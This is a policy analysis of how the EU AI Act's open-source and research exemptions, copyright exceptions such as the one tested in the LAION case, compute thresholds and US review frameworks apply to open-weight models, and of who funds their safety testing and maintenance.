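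This arrangement works much less well for models. A competent programmer can often fix a bug in a software library by changing a few lines of code, then send the correction to the foundation. A model that leaks private data or obeys instructions hidden in a web page has no single faulty line to change, so someone has to train it further or put a filter around it. Further training takes suitable data and computing power, and may damage the model's other abilities. A foundation that holds only the model's name and download page can warn users but cannot produce a corrected version.

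The CRA is also limited to cybersecurity. If an attacker can trick a model into revealing a company's files, a steward's policy could reasonably cover that vulnerability. A model that tells users how to make a poison may be dangerous, but it does not have a cybersecurity vulnerability for a steward to report. The CRA therefore does little to replace the safety test documentation that the AI Act's exemption waives.

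inno3 proposes extending the steward role beyond the CRA. A version for the AI Act could require a foundation to name a contact for reports of misuse, record known flaws and tell hosts about serious ones. These duties would cost little, and providers of exempt models do not have them now. A duty to test or retrain a model would make sense only for an organisation with the data, computing power and staff to do it. In a consortium, that may be the members that trained the model rather than the foundation that owns its name.

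## Non-commercial spin-offs and research bodies

A company can pay a non-profit or university group to build and publish a model or dataset, then use the result in its own products. The company may then benefit from an exemption that it could not have used itself. The term "non-commercial spin-off" covers any such group, whether or not the company founded it. These groups differ from foundations, which usually look after projects that other people built.

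The arrangement has four steps:

1. The company gives the research body money, computing power or staff time.
2. The research body collects the data or trains the model under an exemption, which excuses it from some duties or lets it copy material that the company would have to leave alone.
3. The research body publishes the result free of charge.
4. The company downloads the result, adapts it and sells a product.

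None of these steps is unlawful in itself, and companies fund academic research for many reasons that have nothing to do with regulation.

### Avoision

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows a law's wording but defeats its purpose. The word combines avoidance, which is legal, with evasion, which is not. They include a strategy in their survey of the AI Act only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent in some way, and leaves the firm better off than compliance would. They sort the strategies by whether they target the Act's scope, its exemptions, or the categories that decide how many duties apply. A spin-off can involve both an exemption and a category, because it also affects who counts as the model's provider.

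Intent is the hardest of these tests to apply to a spin-off. Lawmakers exempted open models partly to encourage innovation. If a company pays for a well-documented model that its rivals can also use, the public gets what lawmakers wanted, whatever the company's motive. The arrangement looks more like avoision if the public model is of little use without something the company withheld. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could publish a model without its safety classifier or watermarking system, or one that runs only on hardware few others can afford. They also describe "AI dumping", in which a large firm gives a model away so that AI cannot threaten its market position.

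The financial benefit is smaller than Yew and colleagues suggest. They rely on the €400,000 and 17% estimates, which are for high-risk systems. They also cite fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, which apply to banned practices rather than ordinary model providers. The likely saving of tens of thousands of euros would barely pay one researcher for a year. A company is unlikely to set up a non-profit for that alone, though one that already funds a non-profit might release a model through it.

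Yew and colleagues acknowledge that avoision under the AI Act has been little documented so far because the law is new, so they rely on examples from other fields. Japan used a scientific exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year. In the United States, several defendants in patent cases claimed an exemption for experimental use while trying to raise revenue, and the courts refused it. Judges can therefore examine whether work labelled as research has a commercial purpose, and Yew and colleagues accept that court rulings on the AI Act may make some of the strategies they describe implausible.

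### The research exemption

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models from the whole Act if they were developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This is much broader than the open-source exemption for models, which waives only three duties.

Yew and colleagues think firms could exploit the research exemption because it does not clearly exclude commercial research or require anyone to publish results. A firm could describe product development as research, use the freedom this gives it to recruit competitors' scientists, patent what they find, and give up the exemption only when it is ready to sell. Results can also pass from research into products, especially where one team does both. Some firms deliberately use research-only datasets commercially, which critics call data laundering. The technology writer Andy Baio used that term in 2022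 for companies that avoid accountability by relying on academic and non-profit researchers.

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, read the exemption much more narrowly. It covers putting a model into service, which means supplying it directly to a user or using it oneself. Publishing a model counts as placing it on the market, which the exemption does not mention. A research group could therefore lose the exemption by uploading the weights, even free of charge. They consider this a flaw because major AI conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models, and few academic groups have the time or money to meet the obligations that companies face.

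Both criticisms can be right, because the exemption is loose for private work but strict for published work. A spin-off publishes its results, so it would have to rely on the open-source exemption or argue that it did not supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. Wernick and Meding point out that the meaning of "commercial activity" is unclear.

A company has little need for a spin-off to do unreleased work, because Article 2(8) already exempts its research, testing and development from the Act until it places the model on the market or puts it into service. The research units of companies such as Google and Meta may also qualify for the scientific exemption in some circumstances, though Wernick and Meding call them a borderline case.

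A research body could also pass an unpublished model to a company for joint research. But the European Commission would consider the model to be on the market if the company used it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

### LAION and Stability AI

The best-documented precedent involves an exemption from copyright law rather than from the AI Act. LAION is a non-profit association in Hamburg that publishes free datasets for machine learning. Its dataset LAION-5B lists 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. Stability AI, a London company, helped fund LAION and supplied computing power for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed using LAION's data. Stability AI released the model in August 2022 and sold access to it through its website.

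LAION built LAION-5B from an existing list of image addresses and captions drawn from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each matched its caption, and discarded the poor matches. It then published the addresses and captions of the remaining images, but not the images themselves.

Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading. LAION relied on the exceptions in EU copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. There are two such exceptions:

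- **The general exception** is open to anyone, including companies, but rights holders can opt out.
- **The research exception** is open to research organisations with non-commercial aims, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

A research organisation may therefore copy works that a company may not. This gives a company a much stronger reason to work through a non-profit than the AI Act does, because the company cannot gain the same right by doing more paperwork.

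### The Hamburg judgments

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim in September 2024. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) describes the judgment as the first German decision on the scope of the opt-out in AI training. Pesch (2025), a law professor, published a translation of the judgment with commentary.

The court relied on the research exception. CEPIC's *German federal court to hear landmark AI training copyright case* (2026) quotes an extract of Germany's version, which covers universities, research institutes and "other institutions that conduct scientific research". The court held that building a dataset counts as research if the aim is to gain knowledge from it later. Whether research is commercial depends on the activity, not on how the institution is organised or who finances it. LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away, even though companies might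 train their own models on it.

EU law has a rule against company-controlled research bodies. In the German version, a research organisation cannot use the exception if it cooperates with a private company that has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke argued that this rule applied to LAION. He pointed out that one of its co-founders was head of machine learning operations at a company that had allegedly financed the dataset, and that another member worked there as a research scientist. The court found that these two jobs did not prove decisive influence, and that Kneschke had not alleged preferential access.

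Kneschke also produced a 2021 online chat in which, he said, a LAION co-founder had agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The court did not decide what the chat meant, because Kneschke had not shown that this company had a decisive influence over LAION. The published judgment leaves out the companies' names, but the court indicated that LAION's personal ties were to other companies.

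These findings make the rule hard to use against a spin-off. The person suing has to prove that the same company had both influence and preferential access, and outsiders rarely see grant agreements or board minutes. Under this wording, a company could control a research body completely without triggering the rule, as long as everyone else got the results at the same time.

The appeal failed in December 2025. The appeal court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), reports that the judges agreed that building the dataset was research and that no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. They also held that the general exception applied, because the stock agency had not expressed its opt-out in the machine-readable form that the law requires. The lower court had leaned towards the opposite view on the opt-out, suggesting that software could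 understand a ban written in ordinary language.

If the appeal court is right about the opt-out, a company could also have copied the photograph lawfully, so LAION's research status made no difference. On the lower court's view, only a research organisation could have done so. Pesch notes that more and more websites now publish opt-outs in machine-readable form, so the advantage of being a research organisation should grow on either view.

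The case is ongoing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a further appeal on 3 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026). *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported six days later that the court was poised to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, including questions about the research exception. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) dates the German court's decision to 17 December 2026.

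### What a company gains from a research body's copies

LAION's exemption covers only the copies that LAION made. A company that trains on the dataset benefits from LAION's work in sorting billions of images, but because the dataset contains links, the company must download the images itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. It can use the general exception, but then it has to respect opt-outs.

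A university group that trains the whole model can pass on more, because the university does the copying and the company receives only the weights. The company may still have a copyright problem. Pesch explains that image generators store some training images almost completely, and that under German and EU law such a model contains copies of them.

The LAION case shows that a research body can keep its exemption even when companies fund it, employ its members and use its results. The courts did not have to decide why any company gave money, so the case does not show that Stability AI supported LAION to benefit from the exemption.

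### When the company becomes the provider

The AI Act has no rule about decisive influence over a research body. Its duties for models fall on the provider, and the European Commission explains in its guidelines who counts as the provider in most of the situations a spin-off creates.

| What the company does | Provider of the model | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model developed and publishes it under its own name | The company | Meet the duties for models, unless an exemption applies |
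| Funds a research body that develops a model and publishes it under its own name | The research body | Nothing for the model |
| Builds the research body's model into a product | The research body | Meet any duties for AI systems |
| Does the same with a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU market | The company | Meet the duties for models and systems |
| Modifies the model with more than a third of the original training computation | The company, for the modified model | Meet the duties for models, limited to its changes |

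A company that pays for a model is its provider only if it also places the model on the market under its own name. For example, a company would be the provider if it commissioned a model from a university and published it under its own brand.

Giving a funder early access is riskier for the spin-off. Once a developer supplies a model to another company on the EU market, the Commission considers the model to be on the market and the developer to be its provider. If a non-profit gave its funder the weights in March for use in a product and published them in September, it would have a provider's duties from March but could not meet the open-source conditions until the weights became public in September. The simplest way to avoid this is to give the funder the model at the same time as everyone else.

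Building the model into a product triggers the Act's duties for AI systems, regardless of who trained the model. A spin-off therefore does not reduce the most expensive duties in the Act, such as those on companies that sell high-risk recruitment tools.

A company can do substantial further training on a research body's model before the Commission expects it to act as a provider. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the company can use up to 10^24 more. If the company does not know how much computation went into the original and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk drops to a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. A research body that keeps its training details secret could therefore make its model less useful to its own funder, though outsiders can often estimate the computation from the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

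The test is whether the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is only an indication of this. A company might change a model's risks considerably by removing its safeguards with a small amount of training, far below the threshold. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it may change its approach.

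### A closed product built on a free model

A spin-off could save a company work under the AI Act in one situation. Suppose the company wants to offer a free base model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations and sell a closed premium version that needs another 5 × 10^23.

If the company makes both versions, it has to document the premium one, as does the laboratory in plan (d) above. The one-third threshold does not remove this obligation, because the European Commission regards later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle.

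Now suppose an independent non-profit makes the base model with the company's money and publishes it under its own name. The non-profit qualifies for the exemption. The company then adds the premium training, which takes one-sixth of the original computation, so the company does not become a provider. Neither has to write the technical documentation, although the same two models are in use and the same company paid for them.

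The argument depends on the non-profit and the company being separate. The Commission applies the threshold to companies that are distinct from the original provider and do not act on its behalf, and it decides unclear cases one by one. If the non-profit had no staff of its own and the company's engineers did all the training, the Commission could reasonably conclude that the company had developed both models. A court might agree, particularly if the company's brand appeared on the base model.

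Even a successful separation would save the company only the cost of the documentation, and it would lose some control over its base model. No company is known to have restructured this way. A company that already fine-tunes a university's model gets the same benefit without planning it.

### Corporate groups and the size of fines

Some laws treat a corporate group as a whole. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers of the most powerful models that, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million a year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A large company therefore cannot get below the revenue threshold by moving its model development into a small subsidiary.

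Because that definition depends on control, a non-profit whose board the company appoints would probably be an affiliate, but an independent university group with a grant from the company would not. SB 53 is therefore effective against a spin-off that is only nominally independent, but much less effective against a research body that makes its own decisions.

The AI Act's fines could also encourage companies to leave the provider's role to a smaller body. The maximum fine is €300 million for a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, but €15 million for a non-profit with turnover of €2 million.

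### Independence, budgets and divided responsibility

A research body that sells nothing has no quarterly targets and loses little by delaying a release. It also has less reason to hide poor test results or keep its training data secret. The non-profit LAION let anyone download LAION-5B, its list of links to training images. This openness allowed researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory to find links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, which they reported in December 2023. Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot check it in the same way.

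The case also shows that a small organisation may leave safety checks undone. LAION had warned users that it had not searched the dataset for disturbing content. Kneschke raised the warning in court, but the judges said that the data mining exception does not require such filtering. LAION withdrew the dataset after the Stanford report and published a cleaned version in August 2024, more than two years after the original release. The cleaning did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original version.

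Developers without sales pressure may not do more safety work, because business customers also ask for safeguards. A bank that buys a chatbot, for example, will want to know how easily people can bypass its refusals. The universities that built Apertus had no such customers at the time, and they left jailbreak resistance to the organisations that would run the model. A research body that depends on one funder may still face sales pressure, since the funder can tie its next grant to a product launch.

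Dividing the work between a research body and a company also divides the knowledge needed to fix problems. The research body knows what went into the model but may never see how people misuse the product, while the company sees the misuse but may not know enough about the training to find the cause. If the model is exempt, the AI Act does not require the research body to give the company documentation, or the company to report misuse to the research body.

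A funder is in a better position to solve this than most companies that build on open models. It can require testing, documentation and a reserve for later repairs as conditions of the grant, and promise to share what it learns from its own users. But the rules against sham independence may discourage this. Close involvement in a research body's decisions could count as evidence of decisive influence under copyright law, or of control under SB 53. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the funder to provide the money and stay out of the work, including the safety work.

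## Who pays for models that must be free

The developer of a free model earns nothing from copies of it, however popular it becomes, but still has to pay for training, testing and maintenance. A developer can sell optional services such as hosting without losing the AI Act's exemption, but a university or a non-profit may have nothing to sell. These developers rely on public grants, philanthropy or corporate donations. A few large companies pay for free models out of their profits on other products.

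### Costs before and after release

Most of the spending comes before release, and much of it goes on models that nobody outside the developer uses. Developers run many smaller experiments to choose the data and design for the final model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind OLMo, estimated in *Open by design* (2026) that this exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. At that rate, a developer spends about $4.60 on experiments for every dollar spent on the final model.

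Safety testing before release, refusal training and documentation are also one-off costs. The Future Society's estimate for internal and external evaluations came to about €460,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations. Other safety costs continue for as long as people use the model:

- re-testing it when new jailbreaks or fine-tuning methods appear;
- answering reports of misuse and warning the companies that host it;
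- training and publishing a corrected version;
- keeping any accompanying filter up to date.

Fixes reach fewer users of an open-weight model than of a hosted one, but they cost just as much.

There is some evidence that model developers leave maintenance to others. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studied 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, a free program that runs open-weight models on ordinary computers. Each family of models needs its own code there. Among the 69 families with at least five accepted changes, the median developer had contributed none of the changes for its own family, and all the developers together had contributed 6.7%. The program's core team and people of unknown affiliation made most of the changes.

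These figures cover compatibility, not safety, and a developer may prefer to maintain its own software elsewhere. But compatibility helps a developer win users, while re-testing an old model mostly protects strangers, so developers have even less reason to pay for re-testing.

### Four sources of money

The AI Act's exemption sets no conditions on where a developer's money comes from. Grants and donations fit the ban on monetisation easily, because users pay nothing. The funder's terms affect how long the developer can keep working on the model and what that work can include.

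| Source | Example | What the funder wants | How long it lasts | Safety in the published plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public grant and computing time | OpenEuroLLM | Models for EU languages that European businesses will use | Until January 2028 | A goal, but not a separate deliverable |
| Philanthropy | Ai2's support from Paul Allen's fortune | AI research for the common good | Renewed at the donor's discretion | Not among the priorities its board chair listed |
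| Corporate donation | Nvidia's share of a grant to Ai2 | Open models for science, built on its hardware | Five years | Not named in the project's public abstract |
| Cross-subsidy | Nvidia's Nemotron models | More demand for its chips | As long as it helps sales | No published safety budget |

### Public money: OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres, is building open models for all the EU's official languages. The EU is contributing €20.65 million, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* page. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* puts the total at €37.4 million.

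The consortium also gets computing time. In December, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced an allocation of more than 10 million hours on GPUs, the chips developers use to train models, across four public supercomputers. At a commercial rent of $2 per GPU hour, that would be worth about $20 million, nearly as much as the EU's cash contribution. Still, in *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the project's leader, Jan Hajič, named computing power for the final models as a significant remaining challenge.

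The grant suits the exemption well. The consortium promises to publish its data, code and documentation as well as the weights, which is more than the Act requires, leaving only the licence to check. The final model will probably also stay below the systemic-risk threshold. If each GPU averaged 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the whole allocation would total about 7 × 10^24 operations, and experiments will use part of that. Newer chips could do twice as much, so a single very large training run might still exceed the threshold.

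The plans are vaguer about safety. In its call for proposals, the European Commission asked for appropriate testing of performance, transparency and security. *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, on the project's website, lists more evaluation results, "including AI safety", among the project's aims. But none of the 11 items in *OELLM's Deliverables* is specifically about safety. The closest are a package of evaluation code and a final report on multilingual and regulatory aspects, either of which could include safety tests. The consortium has not published a safety budget.

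The schedule is a bigger problem for safety after release. The final models are due on 31 January 2028, along with the last reports, and nothing on the list is due later. The computing time also ends with the project. At The Future Society's estimate, one round of tests would cost a little over 1% of the €37.4 million. Repeating it every year for five years would cost about €2.3 million, and the published plan does not assign that cost to anyone. The models may not need a full round every year, but even a small team to answer reports would need new money.

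### Philanthropy and its limits

Philanthropists can pay for a model without expecting growth, votes or sales. Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, started in 2023 with about €300 million from backers including the businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé. It published the weights of its speech model Moshi under a licence that requires little more than attribution and is compatible with the exemption.

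Ai2 has depended on Paul Allen's fortune since the Microsoft co-founder set it up in 2014. Its major funders still include the Fund for Science and Technology, part of the Allen family of organisations. When Ai2's chief executive left in 2026 to pursue research on much larger models, the board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that the cost of "extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that such research would be very hard for a non-profit to do. The board has to decide whether keeping up with the technology giants is the best use of donated money.

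Hilf said Ai2 would continue with OLMo and applied work on climate, conservation and health. Ai2's latest language models, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* in November 2026, are small. The largest of the five has 2.7 billion parameters, and by the Commission's rule of thumb, even it would not count as a general-purpose model if Ai2 trained it on fewer than about six trillion tokens.

Limited philanthropic money therefore tends to keep non-profit models small. Small models generally have fewer dangerous abilities, so they need less safety work, but the remaining work still needs funding. Hilf described only the programmes planned for 2026 as fully funded.

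### Corporate donations

Ai2's largest recent award combines $75 million in public money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with $77 million from Nvidia for a five-year project to build open models for scientists (Ai2, 2025). Ai2's releases are fully open, so it should easily meet the exemption's conditions on public information.

NSF wants to speed up research and keep the United States ahead in open models. Nvidia benefits because Ai2's new computing cluster runs on its chips, and researchers who build on Ai2's work will often use the same hardware. This gives Nvidia a reason to support open models, though not a particular reason to support safety tests.

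NSF pays its share in stages. According to HigherGov, a database of US government awards, the agency had formally committed $18.1 million by November 2025, about a quarter of its share. The award runs until July 2030. Its public abstract says the models are to be "kept up to date with recent scientific publications", so the project covers at least one continuing cost, while OpenEuroLLM's list of deliverables covers none. The abstract also mentions documentation, training for young researchers and "open and evolving evaluations", but not safety. The evaluations could include safety tests, but neither the abstract nor Ai2's announcement specifies an amount for them.

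Some smaller parts of the project do have published funding figures. The University of New Hampshire is receiving more than $500,000, partly to manage a community of scientists who will test the models' interfaces and give feedback. A funder could set aside a similar sum for a team that collects reports of misuse.

Companies often tie a donation to a narrower purpose. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change. A climate model is not a general-purpose model, so the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply to it, with or without the exemption. The money also does not help Ai2 test OLMo.

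### Chips that pay for models

Nvidia can afford to give away its Nemotron models because people need chips to run them (Fortune, 2026). It also wants a wider range of customers. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, three direct customers supplied 54% of its revenue, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Some of these may be resellers, but several of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips, such as Amazon and Google, also design their own. If thousands of smaller organisations run free models, Nvidia depends less on any one buyer.

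The size of the subsidy is unknown. A widely circulated figure of $26 billion comes from a financial filing by Nvidia. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* notes that the filing describes cloud computing contracts that support "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is a service that Nvidia sells. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* cited the filing when it reported that Nvidia would spend the $26 billion on open models over five years. The Korean report *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (박, 2026) puts the contracts at about $27 billion at the end of January 2026, running past the company's 2032 financial year. Open models may take a large share of this computing power, but the sum is not a budget for them, and Nvidia has published no safety budget for Nemotron.

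Selling chips is compatible with the exemption as long as people can use the weights without buying Nvidia's chips. A model that ran only on Nvidia's hardware would be a harder case, because the Commission objects when users must buy something else to make a model work. Nvidia's switch to the permissive OpenMDW licence should help its smaller models qualify.

The largest Nemotron model may be too powerful to qualify for the open-source exemption. In August, 박 reported that Nvidia planned a version of Nemotron 4 with about a trillion parameters. If it used 50 billion of them for each token, it would reach the systemic-risk threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Nvidia has since launched a smaller version, Nemotron 4 Super, as Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*.

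A company with steady sales is better placed than a three-year consortium to re-test a model and respond to incidents, but it can stop at any time. If free models no longer helped Nvidia sell chips, it would have little commercial reason to keep maintaining the old ones, and users would have no contract requiring it to.

### Why developers underfund shared safety tools

Developers could save money by sharing filters, test sets and reporting software. Economists call such a tool a public good if one developer's use takes nothing away from the others and nobody can stop those who did not pay from using it.

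Suppose a filter costs €2 million to build and would be worth €300,000 to each of 20 developers. Its total value to them would be €6 million, so it is worth building. But a developer that built it alone would lose €1.7 million. If all 20 split the cost equally, each would pay €100,000 and gain €200,000 overall. Any one of them could do better still by refusing to pay, because the other 19 might build the filter anyway for about €105,000 each. If enough developers reason like this, nobody builds it. The €300,000 also leaves out the benefit to people the filter protects from fraud or abuse, most of whom are not the developers' customers.

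Open software sometimes avoids this problem because a company sells something that depends on it. In llama.cpp, Lee and colleagues counted a median of 40 accepted changes per supported hardware type, compared with five per model family. Chip makers want their products to work with the program. Its early investors kept it independent for some years but not permanently, and in February 2026 its core team joined Hugging Face, whose business depends on people using open models. Apart from firms that sell content moderation, few companies have a similar stake in open safety tools.

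### A pooled fund: ROOST

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, tries to solve this problem with pooled donations. François, in *Launching ROOST*, puts its initial funding at $28 million and describes its philanthropic backers as tackling "a market failure around safety technology". The founding partners include Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and several foundations. ROOST said in a press release that the money, then just over $27 million, is for its first four years, which works out at roughly $7 million a year.

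Discord had a practical reason to join. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*, it had lost access to tools from Smyte, a safety start-up that Twitter bought in 2018. A company can keep running an open tool even if another company buys the supplier.

By November 2026, ROOST had three main projects:

- **Coop** is a system in which moderators review harmful content and report child sexual abuse material. ROOST bought the technology from a start-up in July 2025, rebuilt it so that organisations could run it themselves, and released version 1.0 in June 2026.
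- **Osprey** applies a platform's rules to spot abuse as it happens. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it.
- **The Model Community** distributes open models that detect harmful content. One recent addition, PolicyLM, reads a platform's written policy and scores content against it, as Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) explain in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*.

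In *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), ROOST reports that one unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users cut its safety team's costs by about 95% after switching to Coop. This is a single case, but even a much smaller saving could matter to a non-profit that hosts a free model. More than 50 people have contributed to Coop's code, documentation or testing, so ROOST does not have to pay for all the upkeep.

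Some of the best tools remain under a company's control. OpenAI offers a new classifier for child abuse images free through Coop, but only to organisations whose applications are approved, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The restriction is sensible, since abusers could use an open copy to find images that the classifier misses. But it also means that OpenAI could withdraw the classifier, as Twitter withdrew Smyte's service after buying the company.

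The Linux Foundation hosts another shared project, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Its first products, in August 2026, were a set of guidelines called SAFE and several agent-security tools, according to *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026).

These tools mainly help organisations that run a model or a platform, such as a host that wants to catch abusive accounts or review harmful output. ROOST's three projects do not re-test old models against new attacks. By The Future Society's estimate, ROOST's yearly budget would pay for about a dozen rounds of model evaluations. A fund for re-testing would therefore have to choose the most widely used models or run much cheaper tests.

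## Exemptions that end at a capability threshold or require testing

A developer loses the AI Act's open-source exemption once its model counts as a systemic-risk model, regardless of how it licenses or funds the model. American lawmakers and officials use other cut-offs, such as a higher computation threshold, a company's revenue or a model's hacking ability. A few proposals would give developers legal relief only if they do safety work first.

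### Estimating training computation

The AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 training operations. A developer can estimate its total before it starts training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

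6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is 63% of the threshold. The same model would reach 10^25 after about 24 trillion tokens.

The formula covers only the main training run, but Recital 111 of the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that another model writes for use in training). Suppose the developer uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them adds 4 × 10^24 operations. This brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, which is over the threshold even though the developer's own model is no larger.

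Some computation that makes a model more capable is not counted. The recital covers only work before deployment, so it excludes the computation a model uses to reason through a user's problem. It does not mention the computation used to train the larger model that generated the synthetic text. Trial runs on smaller models probably don't count either, because their parameters do not end up in the finished model. If trial runs took up 82% of the computation, the share Ai2 gives for exploratory work, developing the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in total.

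### Evidence of developers staying below the line

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the threshold, which it may learn before training ends. From then on, an open model loses the three waivers, and its provider takes on the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

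The extra cost is small compared with the cost of training. At $2 an hour for a chip that averages 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^25 operations cost about $28 million. The Future Society estimates that evaluating a smaller model costs about €460,000. That would add roughly 2%, and the other duties would add more. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would be unlikely to cut it by two-thirds to avoid these costs. But a developer planning 1.05 × 10^25 could get below the threshold by dropping 5% of its training data, with little effect on the model.

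Avoidance should therefore produce a cluster of models just under 10^25 operations, like the cluster of French firms with 49 employees. Nobody has documented such a cluster, and it would be hard to find because many developers do not publish their totals. A single model below the threshold is little evidence of avoidance. Apertus is below it, but a university team's budget could explain that by itself. Meta's Llama 3 was also below it, with the same dimensions as the worked example (70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens), but it came out in April 2024, before the Act entered into force. Three months later, Meta published a 405-billion-parameter model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

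### The US review and its exemption for open models

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several US agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or mention open models.

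Companies had reasons to treat the review as more than optional. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

On 4 August, officials described the finished framework to leading AI companies but did not publish it. They said the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only models that were closed-source, had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, but did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The framework also stated that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after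 their release.

#### Conflicting accounts of Chinese models

Reports differed on whether the exemption extended to Chinese models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for open models made by US companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an exemption for open models in general.

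The difference probably had little effect on testing. Ramkumar also reported that the framework asked only makers of closed US models to submit them for review, so a Chinese open model would have skipped the review under either account. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting the government's favor, which Chinese developers do not need (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

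The accounts may matter more for what happens after a model's release. US officials had considered other measures against Chinese models, including a rule that US companies could host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. If the framework's statement about released models covers only American ones, it does not reassure Chinese developers. Outsiders cannot tell which models it covers without seeing the framework's text.

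#### The planned revision

The exemption was provisional from the start. Officials said at the same 4 August meeting that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Nine days later, WIRED reported that they almost certainly would. According to 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of the WIRED report, open models would enter the framework once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and an official expected the change within months.

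The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The day before, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had sent the president a coalition letter asking him to release it (ARI, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews. There appears to be no public record that officials have since added open models, so the last known position is an exemption that they planned to end for the most capable models.

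A separate agreement may still affect some open developers. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights. Because the accord concerns a company's controls, publishing weights would not obviously provide an exemption from the audit.

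### Whether the government should test open models

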